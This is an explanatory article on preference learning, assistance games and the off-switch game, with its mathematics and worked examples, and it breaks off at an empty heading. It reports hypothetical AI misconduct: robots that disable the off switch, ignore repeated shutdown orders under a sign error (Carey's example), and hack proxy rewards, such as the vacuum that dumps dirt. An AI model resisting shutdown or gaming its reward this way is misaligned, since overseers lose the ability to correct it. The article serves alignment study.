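# When an AI's hypothesis space over human preferences excludes the truth

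## Why an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer

In preference learning, an AI system works out what a person wants from what the person does, instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. The motive goes back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. People are rarely sure of this, so one family of proposals has the machine treat the person's objective as unknown. The machine keeps a list of candidate objectives, assigns each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. On certain assumptions, such a machine has a reason to let the person stop it, and nobody has to program obedience in separately.

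Researchers call the AI agent "the robot", even when it is only software, and the person it serves "the human". The robot's hypothesis space is its list of candidates for the true objective. The argument for deferring is short and mostly arithmetic, but it relies on the strong assumption that the true objective is on that list.

### Reading an objective off behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to every course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. A utility function does the same for outcomes, and the two are equivalent in the one-step decisions below. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding the reward function that explains a given behaviour.

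People make mistakes, so the robot needs a model of how choices relate to rewards. The usual model is the noisily rational human, who picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the formula in roughly this form. If the human's reward function is $r$ and she faces a set $C$ of options, she picks option $c$ with probability

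$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures her reliability. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. Only differences in reward matter, so she seldom chooses wrongly when one option is much better, and she chooses almost at random when the options are almost equally good. For pairs of options the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. It is therefore widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons between two answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model.

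Bayes' rule then turns a choice into evidence. The robot multiplies the prior probability of each candidate by the probability that a human with that reward function would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\, P(r)$$

Suppose a robot can cross a room over a rug or go around it, and it has two candidates for what the human wants, equally likely at first. Under the first, she wants the rug clean, and going around is worth 2 units more. Under the second, she only wants speed, and going across is worth 1 unit more. She chooses the way around. With $\beta = 1$, that choice has probability 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so the probability of the clean-rug candidate rises from 0.5 to about 0.77. The robot would learn more from the same choice if it took her to be more reliable. With $\beta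 = 3$, the probability would rise to about 0.95.

Jeon and colleagues mainly argue that many kinds of behaviour fit this scheme once someone has specified what the human was choosing between. For example, they treat pressing an off button as choosing "stop here and stay put" over "carry on as planned", so the robot should lower its estimate of how good its plan was.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the general setting, a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, computed from the human's reward function. Only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that fixes this function, but both players know the probability distribution from which $\theta$ comes. Other researchers call the game an assistance game or an assistance POMDP, according to the survey *AI Alignment*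 (2023). (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters.) The 2016 paper also proves that the two players can reach the best joint result with a robot that considers only the current state of the world and its own probabilities for $\theta$.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.51$ and the robot starts out considering every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human were acting alone, she would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, which are worth 1.00. A robot that expects her to act this way would see two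 paperclips, infer that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot understands that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The gain depends on the robot reading the gesture as she meant it. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies another game, in which the human's moves encode what she knows. Coded moves could achieve the best possible learning, but the result became arbitrarily bad when the robot used the wrong key to decode them.

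### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the setting to a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, though she could not have written down a general rule for computing it. The robot has only a probability distribution over $U$. It moves first and has three options. It can bypass her and act at once, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

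| Robot's move | Human switches it off | Human lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | $U$ |

Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ proceed. The robot's incentive to defer, which the paper calls Delta, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}$$

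Theorem 1 applies when the human is rational, meaning that they let the action proceed exactly when $U \ge 0$. $\Delta$ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns nonzero probability to both $U > 0$ and $U < 0$.

The proof compares deferring with acting and with switching off. If the action is good, the human allows it, so deferring and acting have the same result. If the action is bad, acting causes a loss and deferring yields zero. The advantage of deferring over acting is therefore the probability of a bad action times its average loss. Switching off also yields zero when the action is bad, but it forgoes the gain when the action is good, so deferring's advantage over it is the probability of a good action times its average gain. $\Delta$ is the smaller of these two advantages. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot considers both signs of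 $U$ possible.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped prove the theorem, gave a worked example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) sets it out in full. Rob is an AI assistant and Alice is its user. Rob could book her an expensive hotel but is unsure how much she would value the booking, and it treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely. Booking outright is then worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that the value is positive and Alice approves, and the average value in those cases is 30. In the other 40% she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright, so $\Delta$ is 8. The proof gives the same figure, because deferring has a 40% chance of avoiding a loss that averages 20.

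If Rob could not ask Alice, its uncertainty would make no difference. It could replace the range from −40 to 60 with the average, 10, and book. The same is true of any agent that maximises expected reward and cannot learn more about that reward, which explains why AI research could ignore uncertainty about objectives for so long. The off switch changes the calculation only because Alice's answer depends on $U$. If a coin toss decided whether the booking went ahead, deferring would be worth some fraction of 10, and Rob would do better to book.

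A robot that is nearly sure its action is good still has a reason to defer, but the incentive is small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed that when the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve, $\Delta$ grows with the spread of the curve, shrinks as its mean moves away from zero in either direction, and approaches zero as the spread does. A robot that is certain of $U$ is at best indifferent about asking a rational human, and any chance that she will choose wrongly gives it a reason not to ask.

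Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. Let $p_+$ be the robot's probability that the action is good and $e_+$ its average value in that case, and let $p_-$ and $e_-$ be the same for a bad action (so $e_-$ is negative). Let $\varepsilon_+$ be the chance that the human vetoes a good action and $\varepsilon_-$ the chance that she approves a bad one. In this notation,

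$$\text{value of deferring} = p_+(1-\varepsilon_+)\,e_+ + p_-\,\varepsilon_-\,e_-$$

With both error rates at zero and the hotel's numbers, this gives 18 again. Errors reduce the first term and increase the second, and enough of them make asking worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem with a human who sends the robot signals about her preferences. There too, the robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational. If she is not, it leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

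### The link to free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a much older theorem about evidence. The statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof of it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. According to the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. If the evidence can come out as $E_1, E_2$ and so on, and $u(a)$ is the utility of act $a$, then

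$$\sum_k P(E_k)\, \max_a E[u(a) \mid E_k] \;\ge\; \max_a E[u(a)]$$

On the right-hand side, the agent chooses one act without seeing the evidence. On the left, it chooses the best act for each result. It could still choose the same act every time, which would make the two sides equal, so the left side is never smaller. It is larger whenever different results would lead to different acts.

In the hotel case, the evidence is Alice's answer. Rob's best act is to book if she says yes, which is worth 30 on average, and to do nothing if she says no. The left-hand side is 18 and the right-hand side is 10.

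In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms identifies several conditions that the proof of Good's theorem leaves unstated. The agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, and gathering information must not change the options available. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions and cites work showing that the theorem fails without each of them. The theorem also fails under some cautious decision rules, so an agent that follows one may prefer not to know.

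Deferring also requires more of the robot than learning does. The guarantee in Good's theorem depends on the agent being free to disregard the evidence it hears. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that, under the cautious decision rule it studies, free information cannot have negative value if the agent may ignore it, but can if the agent must act on it. A robot that defers has given up this freedom, because it cannot hear "no" and book anyway. If Alice is rational, Rob loses nothing by giving it up, since he would never want to overrule her. Neth shows that once her answers can mislead, listening to her and obeying her can differ in value.

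### What the robot has to get right

The robot computes every expectation in these arguments with its own probabilities. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that those probabilities match the true distribution of $U$, and in an assistance game both players know the true prior from the start. So the proofs concern a robot that may be uncertain about the human but has no mistaken beliefs about them. The off-switch paper leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work.

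Part of Theorem 1 holds even when the robot has the wrong distribution for $U$. The robot still expects no loss from deferring to a human it believes is infallible. But a sensible robot allows for human error, so it has to weigh the human's veto against its own estimate, which may be wrong. A designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its belief had the same spread as the correct Bayesian answer. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to ask, but past that point it lowered the value the robot produced, more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

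A model of the human consists of a hypothesis space of candidate objectives and a rule linking objectives to choices. The model is misspecified when it excludes the truth. Evidence can correct a model that includes the truth but gives it a low probability. For example, a candidate that starts at odds of one in a million against its rival, but assigns each observation twice the probability its rival does, becomes equally probable after about twenty observations. A missing candidate has probability zero and stays there whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. A model can be misspecified in several ways, which cause different problems.

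The simplest way for an AI's hypothesis space to exclude the truth is to leave out a feature the person cares about. Suppose all of Rob's candidate models of Alice's preferences score hotels by price and distance, but Alice cares about street noise. Rob has to attribute her refusals of noisy rooms to price or distance, or treat them as mistakes. Hadfield-Menell proved that if a robot can depart from a person's orders and its model omits something that person cares about, it keeps taking suboptimal actions, with positive probability, indefinitely.

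Sometimes the hypotheses include the right feature but use it in the wrong formula. A textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig describes a vacuum-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. The objective includes dirt, as it should, but the designers wanted a clean floor. If a hypothesis space contained many weights for "dirt picked up" but nothing about the state of the floor, every hypothesis in it would have this flaw. In the extreme case, the sign is wrong, and every hypothesis assigns positive value to something the person considers a loss.

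The model of how people choose may also be wrong, even when the list of objectives is fine. In the noisily rational model, errors are random and average out over many choices, but human errors often lean in one direction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring (the influence of the first number a person sees) in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. If Alice tends to pick rooms that display a crossed-out higher price, Rob will conclude that she likes the rooms themselves, and it will grow more confident with each such booking. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

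The last possibility is that no utility function describes what the person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not find them equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better flat abroad, should decide the matter, but it may not. A utility function cannot express this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that if human values cannot be measured on a common scale, the "true utility function" that assistance games try to estimate does not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They cite experiments in which people had gaps of this kind in their preferences, and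 infer that a utility function is at best an approximation of what someone wants.

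## What preference learning settles on when every candidate is wrong

A robot whose candidates are all wrong still updates its beliefs in the usual way. The rescaling step in Bayes' rule removes any information about how well the candidates did as a group. If two candidates both gave an observation a probability of one in a thousand, the robot's belief doesn't change, just as it wouldn't if both had given it a probability of one half. Only differences between candidates can change the belief, so the robot learns which candidate is best but not whether any of them is right.

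### How a robot becomes sure of a preference nobody has

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a person, who pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot can't represent that wish, because it considers only how high she wants the cup. Under candidate A, she wants the cup low, and 80% of her pushes should lower it. Under candidate B, she wants it high, and only 20% should. She doesn't actually care about height, but because of how the arm bends, pushing it away from her lowers the cup 60% of the time.

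Each push that lowers the cup multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and every other push divides them by 4. If 30 of 50 pushes lowered the cup, the other 20 cancel all but ten of those factors of 4. A robot that started with even odds now gives odds of $4^{10}$, about a million to one, that she wants the cup low.

A isn't a good predictor. Treating every push as a coin toss would have given those 50 results a probability about 68 times as high as A did. But no candidate on the robot's list corresponds to a coin toss, so doing worse than one doesn't lower the probability the robot assigns to A.

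The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a candidate predicts. If a push really lowers the cup with probability $p$ and the candidate's figure is $q$, the divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. With $p = 0.6$, it is 0.105 for A and 0.382 for B. On average, each push adds the difference, 0.277, to the natural log of the odds for A. Fifty pushes add 13.9, which again corresponds to odds of about a million to one. If both candidates were far worse but the difference between them stayed the same, the robot would become certain just as fast.

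Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the general result that, as observations accumulate, belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for hypothesis spaces that no finite list of parameters can describe. Belief again ends up near the best-fitting candidates that the prior allows, at a speed that depends on the size of the space and on how much prior probability lies close to those candidates.

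When several candidates tie for best fit, belief need not converge in any sense, as Berk showed with an example. Suppose the arm bends differently, and her pushes lower the cup exactly half the time. A and B now fit equally badly, with a divergence of 0.223 each, and the robot's odds between them move up or down at random by a factor of 4 with every push. After 50 pushes, there is a 48% chance that the odds are at least 4,096 to 1 in one direction or the other. They keep returning to even and then swinging further out, so the robot is very sure of one candidate at one time and of the other later. This can't happen if the truth is on the list and no other candidate makes the same predictions, because the truth is then the only best-fitting candidate.

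### When the robot's actions shape its evidence

In the example so far, the pushes arrive at the same rates whatever the robot believes. But a robot that serves someone acts on its beliefs, and the person reacts to its actions.

The robot's effect on the evidence it sees does limited harm if the true candidate is on the list. That candidate has a divergence of zero whatever the robot does, so on average the evidence never counts against it. The robot may fail to learn if it never tries anything informative, but its behaviour doesn't drive it away from the truth. When every candidate is wrong, however, the one that fits best can change with the robot's behaviour.

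Suppose the arm carries the cup low whenever A is more probable and high whenever B is. Suppose also that 60% of the pushes raise the cup when the arm is low, and 60% lower it when the arm is high. When the robot favors A, it carries the cup low, sees mostly upward pushes, and comes to favor B. It then carries the cup high, sees mostly downward pushes, and comes to favor A again. This cycle continues indefinitely, and the robot's odds hover around even.

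With the percentages reversed, she mostly pushes a low arm lower and a high arm higher, so whichever candidate gets ahead produces evidence for itself. Two identical robots serving the same person can end up certain of opposite preferences, depending on how the first few pushes happen to go.

In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo named such resting points Berk–Nash equilibria. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's actions are the best ones given its belief, and its belief includes only the candidates that best fit the data those actions generate. The self-confirming kitchen has two stable equilibria, one with the cup low and the robot certain of A, the other with the cup high and the robot certain of B. In the alternating kitchen, if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the robot in equilibrium uses each height half the time and its belief stays at even odds. The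 definition doesn't require any of these equilibria to suit the person.

Deliberate experimentation doesn't remove the difficulty. In Thompson sampling, a common method, the agent draws a candidate at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that candidate were true. If the truth is on the list, the random draws help the agent keep trying alternatives until the evidence identifies the true candidate. In the alternating kitchen, the robot would keep drawing A and B about equally often forever. In the self-confirming kitchen, it would almost stop experimenting just when it most needed to experiment. Once the odds for A reach a million to one, it carries the cup high only about once in a million trips. What a deferring robot learns similarly depends on its own choices, since the human approves or vetoes only what it proposes.

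### Good predictions from the wrong motive

KL divergence compares predictions of behaviour, but the robot needs an objective to plan with, and a candidate can predict behaviour perfectly while being the wrong objective. Suppose the robotic arm in the original example had a full range of candidates, from a strong wish for a low cup to a strong wish for a high one. With a reliability of $\beta = 1$, it would settle on a mild wish for a low cup, worth 0.41 units. That candidate matches the actual 60% chance of a downward push, so its divergence is zero. The robot would predict the cup's movements as well as anyone could, but it would carry the cup low and as close to her body as was convenient.

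Such mistakes are more likely when people work towards distant goals. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A robot that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A robot that models her as following a long-term plan could reach 100%, but small errors about how the plan works might bring it below 99%, and the wrong motive would then fit her actions better.

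They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days, a robot that assumed she was noisily rational became very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it, the robot attributed her choices mostly to noise instead of inferring that she had cared all along, and its estimate went back to roughly where it had started. A second robot, which allowed that she might overweight immediate costs, never became confident that she was indifferent. Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own argument: someone who works towards a goal does the work differently from someone who enjoys it, so with enough detail the right motive should predict better. They reply that in the language models of the time, crude models of word sequences predicted text better than models that accounted for grammar.

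*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a small example to show how much harm can follow from mistaking a means for an end. An agent can reach a terminal goal worth a large reward $M$, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way to the goal is an intermediate state with no value of its own. If the learned reward function wrongly gives this state $M/20$ but is right everywhere else, the agent maximizes its learned reward by staying there forever, collecting $M/20$ at every step and never reaching the goal.

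### The cost of a missing attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimises an objective that leaves out some of what the human values. A state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and the human always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot's objective includes only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the robot changes the world gradually until that objective can go no higher. Here a designer gives the robot its objective, but a robot that has settled on a best-fitting candidate with a missing attribute is in the same position once it acts on that candidate.

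If the process comes to rest, every unmentioned attribute has reached its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower it a little further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that its objective does mention. This doesn't yet show that the human is worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. For that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the states that resources permit and that reach this level form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can ensure this, for instance when each extra unit of an attribute brings the human less and less for the resources it uses.
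- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level, whichever incomplete objective it has and however it optimises it. The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. If none can go below zero, the designers would do best with 5 of each, a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In the simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes the system pursued.

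The second condition matters more than it may seem to. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a case with two attributes, $x$ and $y$, which matter equally and can't be negative. Resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the robot maximizes only $x$, so it ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. For someone who started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but for someone who started with 2 of each, it rises slightly from 4. The loss is limited because $y$ can't fall below 0, and the theorem doesn't establish where such limits lie in real life.

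Neth also argues that compactness excludes too much. It rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although optimising an incomplete objective can be harmful with such functions too. Leaving something out of the objective is sometimes harmless. If resources require $x + y \le 5$ and the human values $y$ twice as much as $x$, a robot that knows only about $y$ does exactly what she would want. The other cases go wrong because the best state for the human contains some of everything.

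Even a robot that values every attribute the human values can still choose badly if it trades them off at different rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such a robot. It ends in an efficient state, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Depending on its trade-offs, it could prefer any efficient state, including the one the human likes least. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI manager cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and some trade-off rates lead it to sacrifice satisfaction entirely for more meals. A robot that has the right features but infers the wrong weights is therefore safe only if the human would find every efficient state tolerable.

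Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that a human can still benefit from an incomplete objective by repeatedly replacing it, provided the robot lets her. At regular intervals, she gives the robot a new objective that mentions the $J$ attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they use. If the robot works slowly enough and wastes nothing, each round leaves her better off, until her $J+1$ most important attributes matter equally. If the robot could also avoid changing anything its objective didn't mention, a variant of this procedure would reach the best possible state. If the robot may be wasteful, then in the worst case it destroys a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and she can protect herself only by switching it off immediately.

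### Errors about how people choose

Even when the true objective is on the list, a wrong rule for linking objectives to choices can do as much damage as leaving it off. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the human a robot can make and still infer a usable reward function from unlimited data. Their lenient standard requires the inferred function to lead to the same best behaviour as the true one, while their strict standard requires both functions to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

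| Robot's model of the human | Errors tolerated under the lenient standard | Errors tolerated under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses optimally | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if she takes the best actions most often in every situation | A wrong value of $\beta$ only |
| Trades reward against unpredictability (maximal causal entropy) | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability only |

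The noisily rational model does fairly well even if the human doesn't follow the exponential formula, or anything like it, as long as her most frequent choice is always the best available action. This condition allows for random slips, but not for a bias that consistently leads her to a worse option.

But none of the models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much she discounts the future or about what her actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. The two can be about 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour identically. In 2023 Skalse and Abate had supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct result.

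Suppose someone receives a reward of 90 on entering a room and a penalty of 100 on leaving it one step later. If she values reward one step later at 0.9 times reward now, the two cancel and don't affect her behaviour. If she values it at 0.91 times, they add up to a net penalty of 1. If both were a million times larger, they would still cancel at 0.9, but at 0.91 the net penalty would be a million. A robot that assumes the wrong rate therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether such terms belong in the reward function, however large they are.

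Skalse and Abate prove something similar about small errors in predicted behaviour. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, including the noisily rational one, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as the scale allows and yet lead to almost the same behaviour. This can happen when the stakes are small. If one option is better by 0.01 and $\beta = 1$, a noisily rational person chooses it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.01, she chooses it 49.75% of the time. A model of her that is off by half a percentage point can therefore be wrong about which option is better for her. This hardly matters for the choices the robot observed, where little was at stake, but it matters if the robot goes on to produce the worse option in bulk.

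These are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions, and most errors will do less harm. One could also shorten the list of candidates until no such pairs remain, but Skalse and Abate point out that the shorter list must still contain the true reward function. We are not close to a perfect model of the human either. Skalse (2025) says in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

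Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied the same problem in 2022, with a more hopeful result. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk on this line of work, Dragan (2023) said that a tiny error in just the wrong part of the human model can have a catastrophic effect on the inferred reward. But under a condition called log-concavity, a better model of the human guarantees a better reward model. Roughly, the condition requires that the probability of the observed behaviour fall off faster and faster as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values. Dragan thought that human behaviour probably doesn't meet this condition, but almost does.

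Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown when the strong form of the condition holds, and that the 2022 paper assumes a single best-fitting reward function when there are usually many. They also reject its use of ordinary numerical distance to compare reward functions. In the small-stakes example, the values 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart, yet they lead to opposite actions. So the guarantee is useful when the numbers themselves matter, but much less so when the robot will optimise hard for anything with a positive value.

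Robots can also be wrong about what the human was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is next to it. A robot that thinks she considered both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

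Researchers used simulated grid worlds containing patches of lava to test what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a human has. A simulated human showed the robot the best route available to her, and the robot interpreted her choice as if she had picked from a different set of routes. The researchers then measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. Median regret was zero for every type of error they tried, so a wrong choice set often made no difference. Mean regret was high, at 2.06, only when the robot wrongly thought the best route was available to her and also didn't know about some of her real options. The worst case reached 24.7. When the robot knew of all her options, or when the best route really was available to her, mean regret was 0.23 or less.

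The very bad cases arose when the human's best available route was the worst one on the robot's list. The robot saw her take a long path through a lot of lava, assumed she could have taken a shorter path with less, and inferred that she preferred lava and long paths. This was the opposite of the truth, even though the true reward function was among the robot's candidates. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming people have more options than they do. In their simulations, this helped slightly on average, provided the best route was one she could actually take.

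### Reward models for chatbots

A chatbot's reward model is a neural network that scores answers. Developers train it to make the raters' comparisons as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, which, with plenty of data, amounts to minimising KL divergence. Training produces one function instead of a probability for each candidate, but if it works well, that function is the best fit among those the network can express, as in Berk's theorem.

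One common way to exclude the truth is to give every answer a single score when different users want different things. Suppose 70% of users are novices, who prefer a long answer to a short one 75% of the time, and 30% are experts, who prefer the long one only 2% of the time. The reward model has no information about which group a user belongs to. Overall the long answer wins 53.1% of comparisons, so the best-fitting score puts it ahead by 0.12. But the same formula applied to each group separately makes the long answer worth 1.10 more than the short one to a novice and 3.89 less to an expert, which averages to 0.40 less across all users. The best fit has the wrong sign because it depends on how often each answer wins, and a win rate can't exceed 100% however strong the preference. More data of the same kind would only make the wrong sign more certain.

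Cross and colleagues show that a closer fit on average doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise. They consider a training process that ensures the AI's values differ from the human's by more than a small tolerance in only a small share of cases. However small the tolerance and the share, some value function meets this condition but is disastrous to optimise. It agrees with the human nearly everywhere, but has a narrow spike in value at the state she considers worst, and a powerful enough optimiser will find the spike. In their simplest example, an AI controls two railway switches and values three of the four settings exactly as the human does, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide.

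The proof shows that such functions exist, but not how often training would produce one, and Cross and colleagues admit that their spiked function isn't natural. Milder versions do occur in practice. Neth cites 2023 experiments in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against a simplified reward model. As optimisation continued, the learned score kept rising, while the score it was meant to approximate rose and then fell.

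## How deference fails when the robot's model is wrong

A robot with the wrong objective does limited harm if people can still stop it. In the off-switch game they can, because the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about what she wants. But it interprets that evidence using its own set of hypotheses about her preferences. If those hypotheses are wrong in certain ways, the robot learns nothing from her order to stop, or takes it for a mistake.

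### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a small game in which deference fails because the robot's model is wrong. An incorrigible robot resists correction or shutdown. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.

The robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so the risky action brings her either a gain of 2 or a loss of 50. Only she knows $\theta$. At each step, she recommends an action and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot assumes she recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

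There is a 90% chance that the robot has the correct formula and only needs to find out $\theta$. There is a 10% chance that its formula contains a sign error and reads $2 + 52\theta$. The robot doesn't consider this possibility.

| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value in the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

The faulty formula ranks the risky action above the safe one for both values of $\theta$, so a robot using it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In the 5% of games where the formula is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected result. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of games can't make up for this loss. Even if everything else goes as well as it can, her average result is −1.05, so she would do better never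 to start the robot.

Carey then adds an off switch, which the human can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the action takes effect. Switching off is worth 0. A robot with the correct formula obeys an order to switch off, because the order is strong evidence that $\theta$ is 1. The human would hardly ever give it if the action were worth 2. The faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth either 2 or 54, so it treats the order as a mistake. It considers this mistake equally unlikely under both values of $\theta$, so by Bayes' rule the order doesn't change the probabilities it assigns to them, however often the human repeats it. The game still has a negative expected value for her, whatever she does.

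Under the off-switch theorem, a robot has a positive incentive to defer only if it thinks its action might be bad. The faulty robot is uncertain only about whether the action is good or very good, and since it allows for human error, it prefers not to defer. Carey traces the failure to the assumption that the robot's probabilities are correct. The faulty robot starts with the right probabilities for $\theta$ but connects $\theta$ to the wrong rewards, so the human's orders don't lead it towards the truth.

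The human could expect to gain from the game if the chance of a sign error were below about 6%, but the faulty robot would ignore the shutdown order at any probability of error. Carey notes that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate can cause similar trouble. An off switch is meant for cases where the other safeguards have failed, but Carey objects that in this design the switch works only if the prior and the reward formula are free of serious errors. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module.

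### Orders that no candidate can explain

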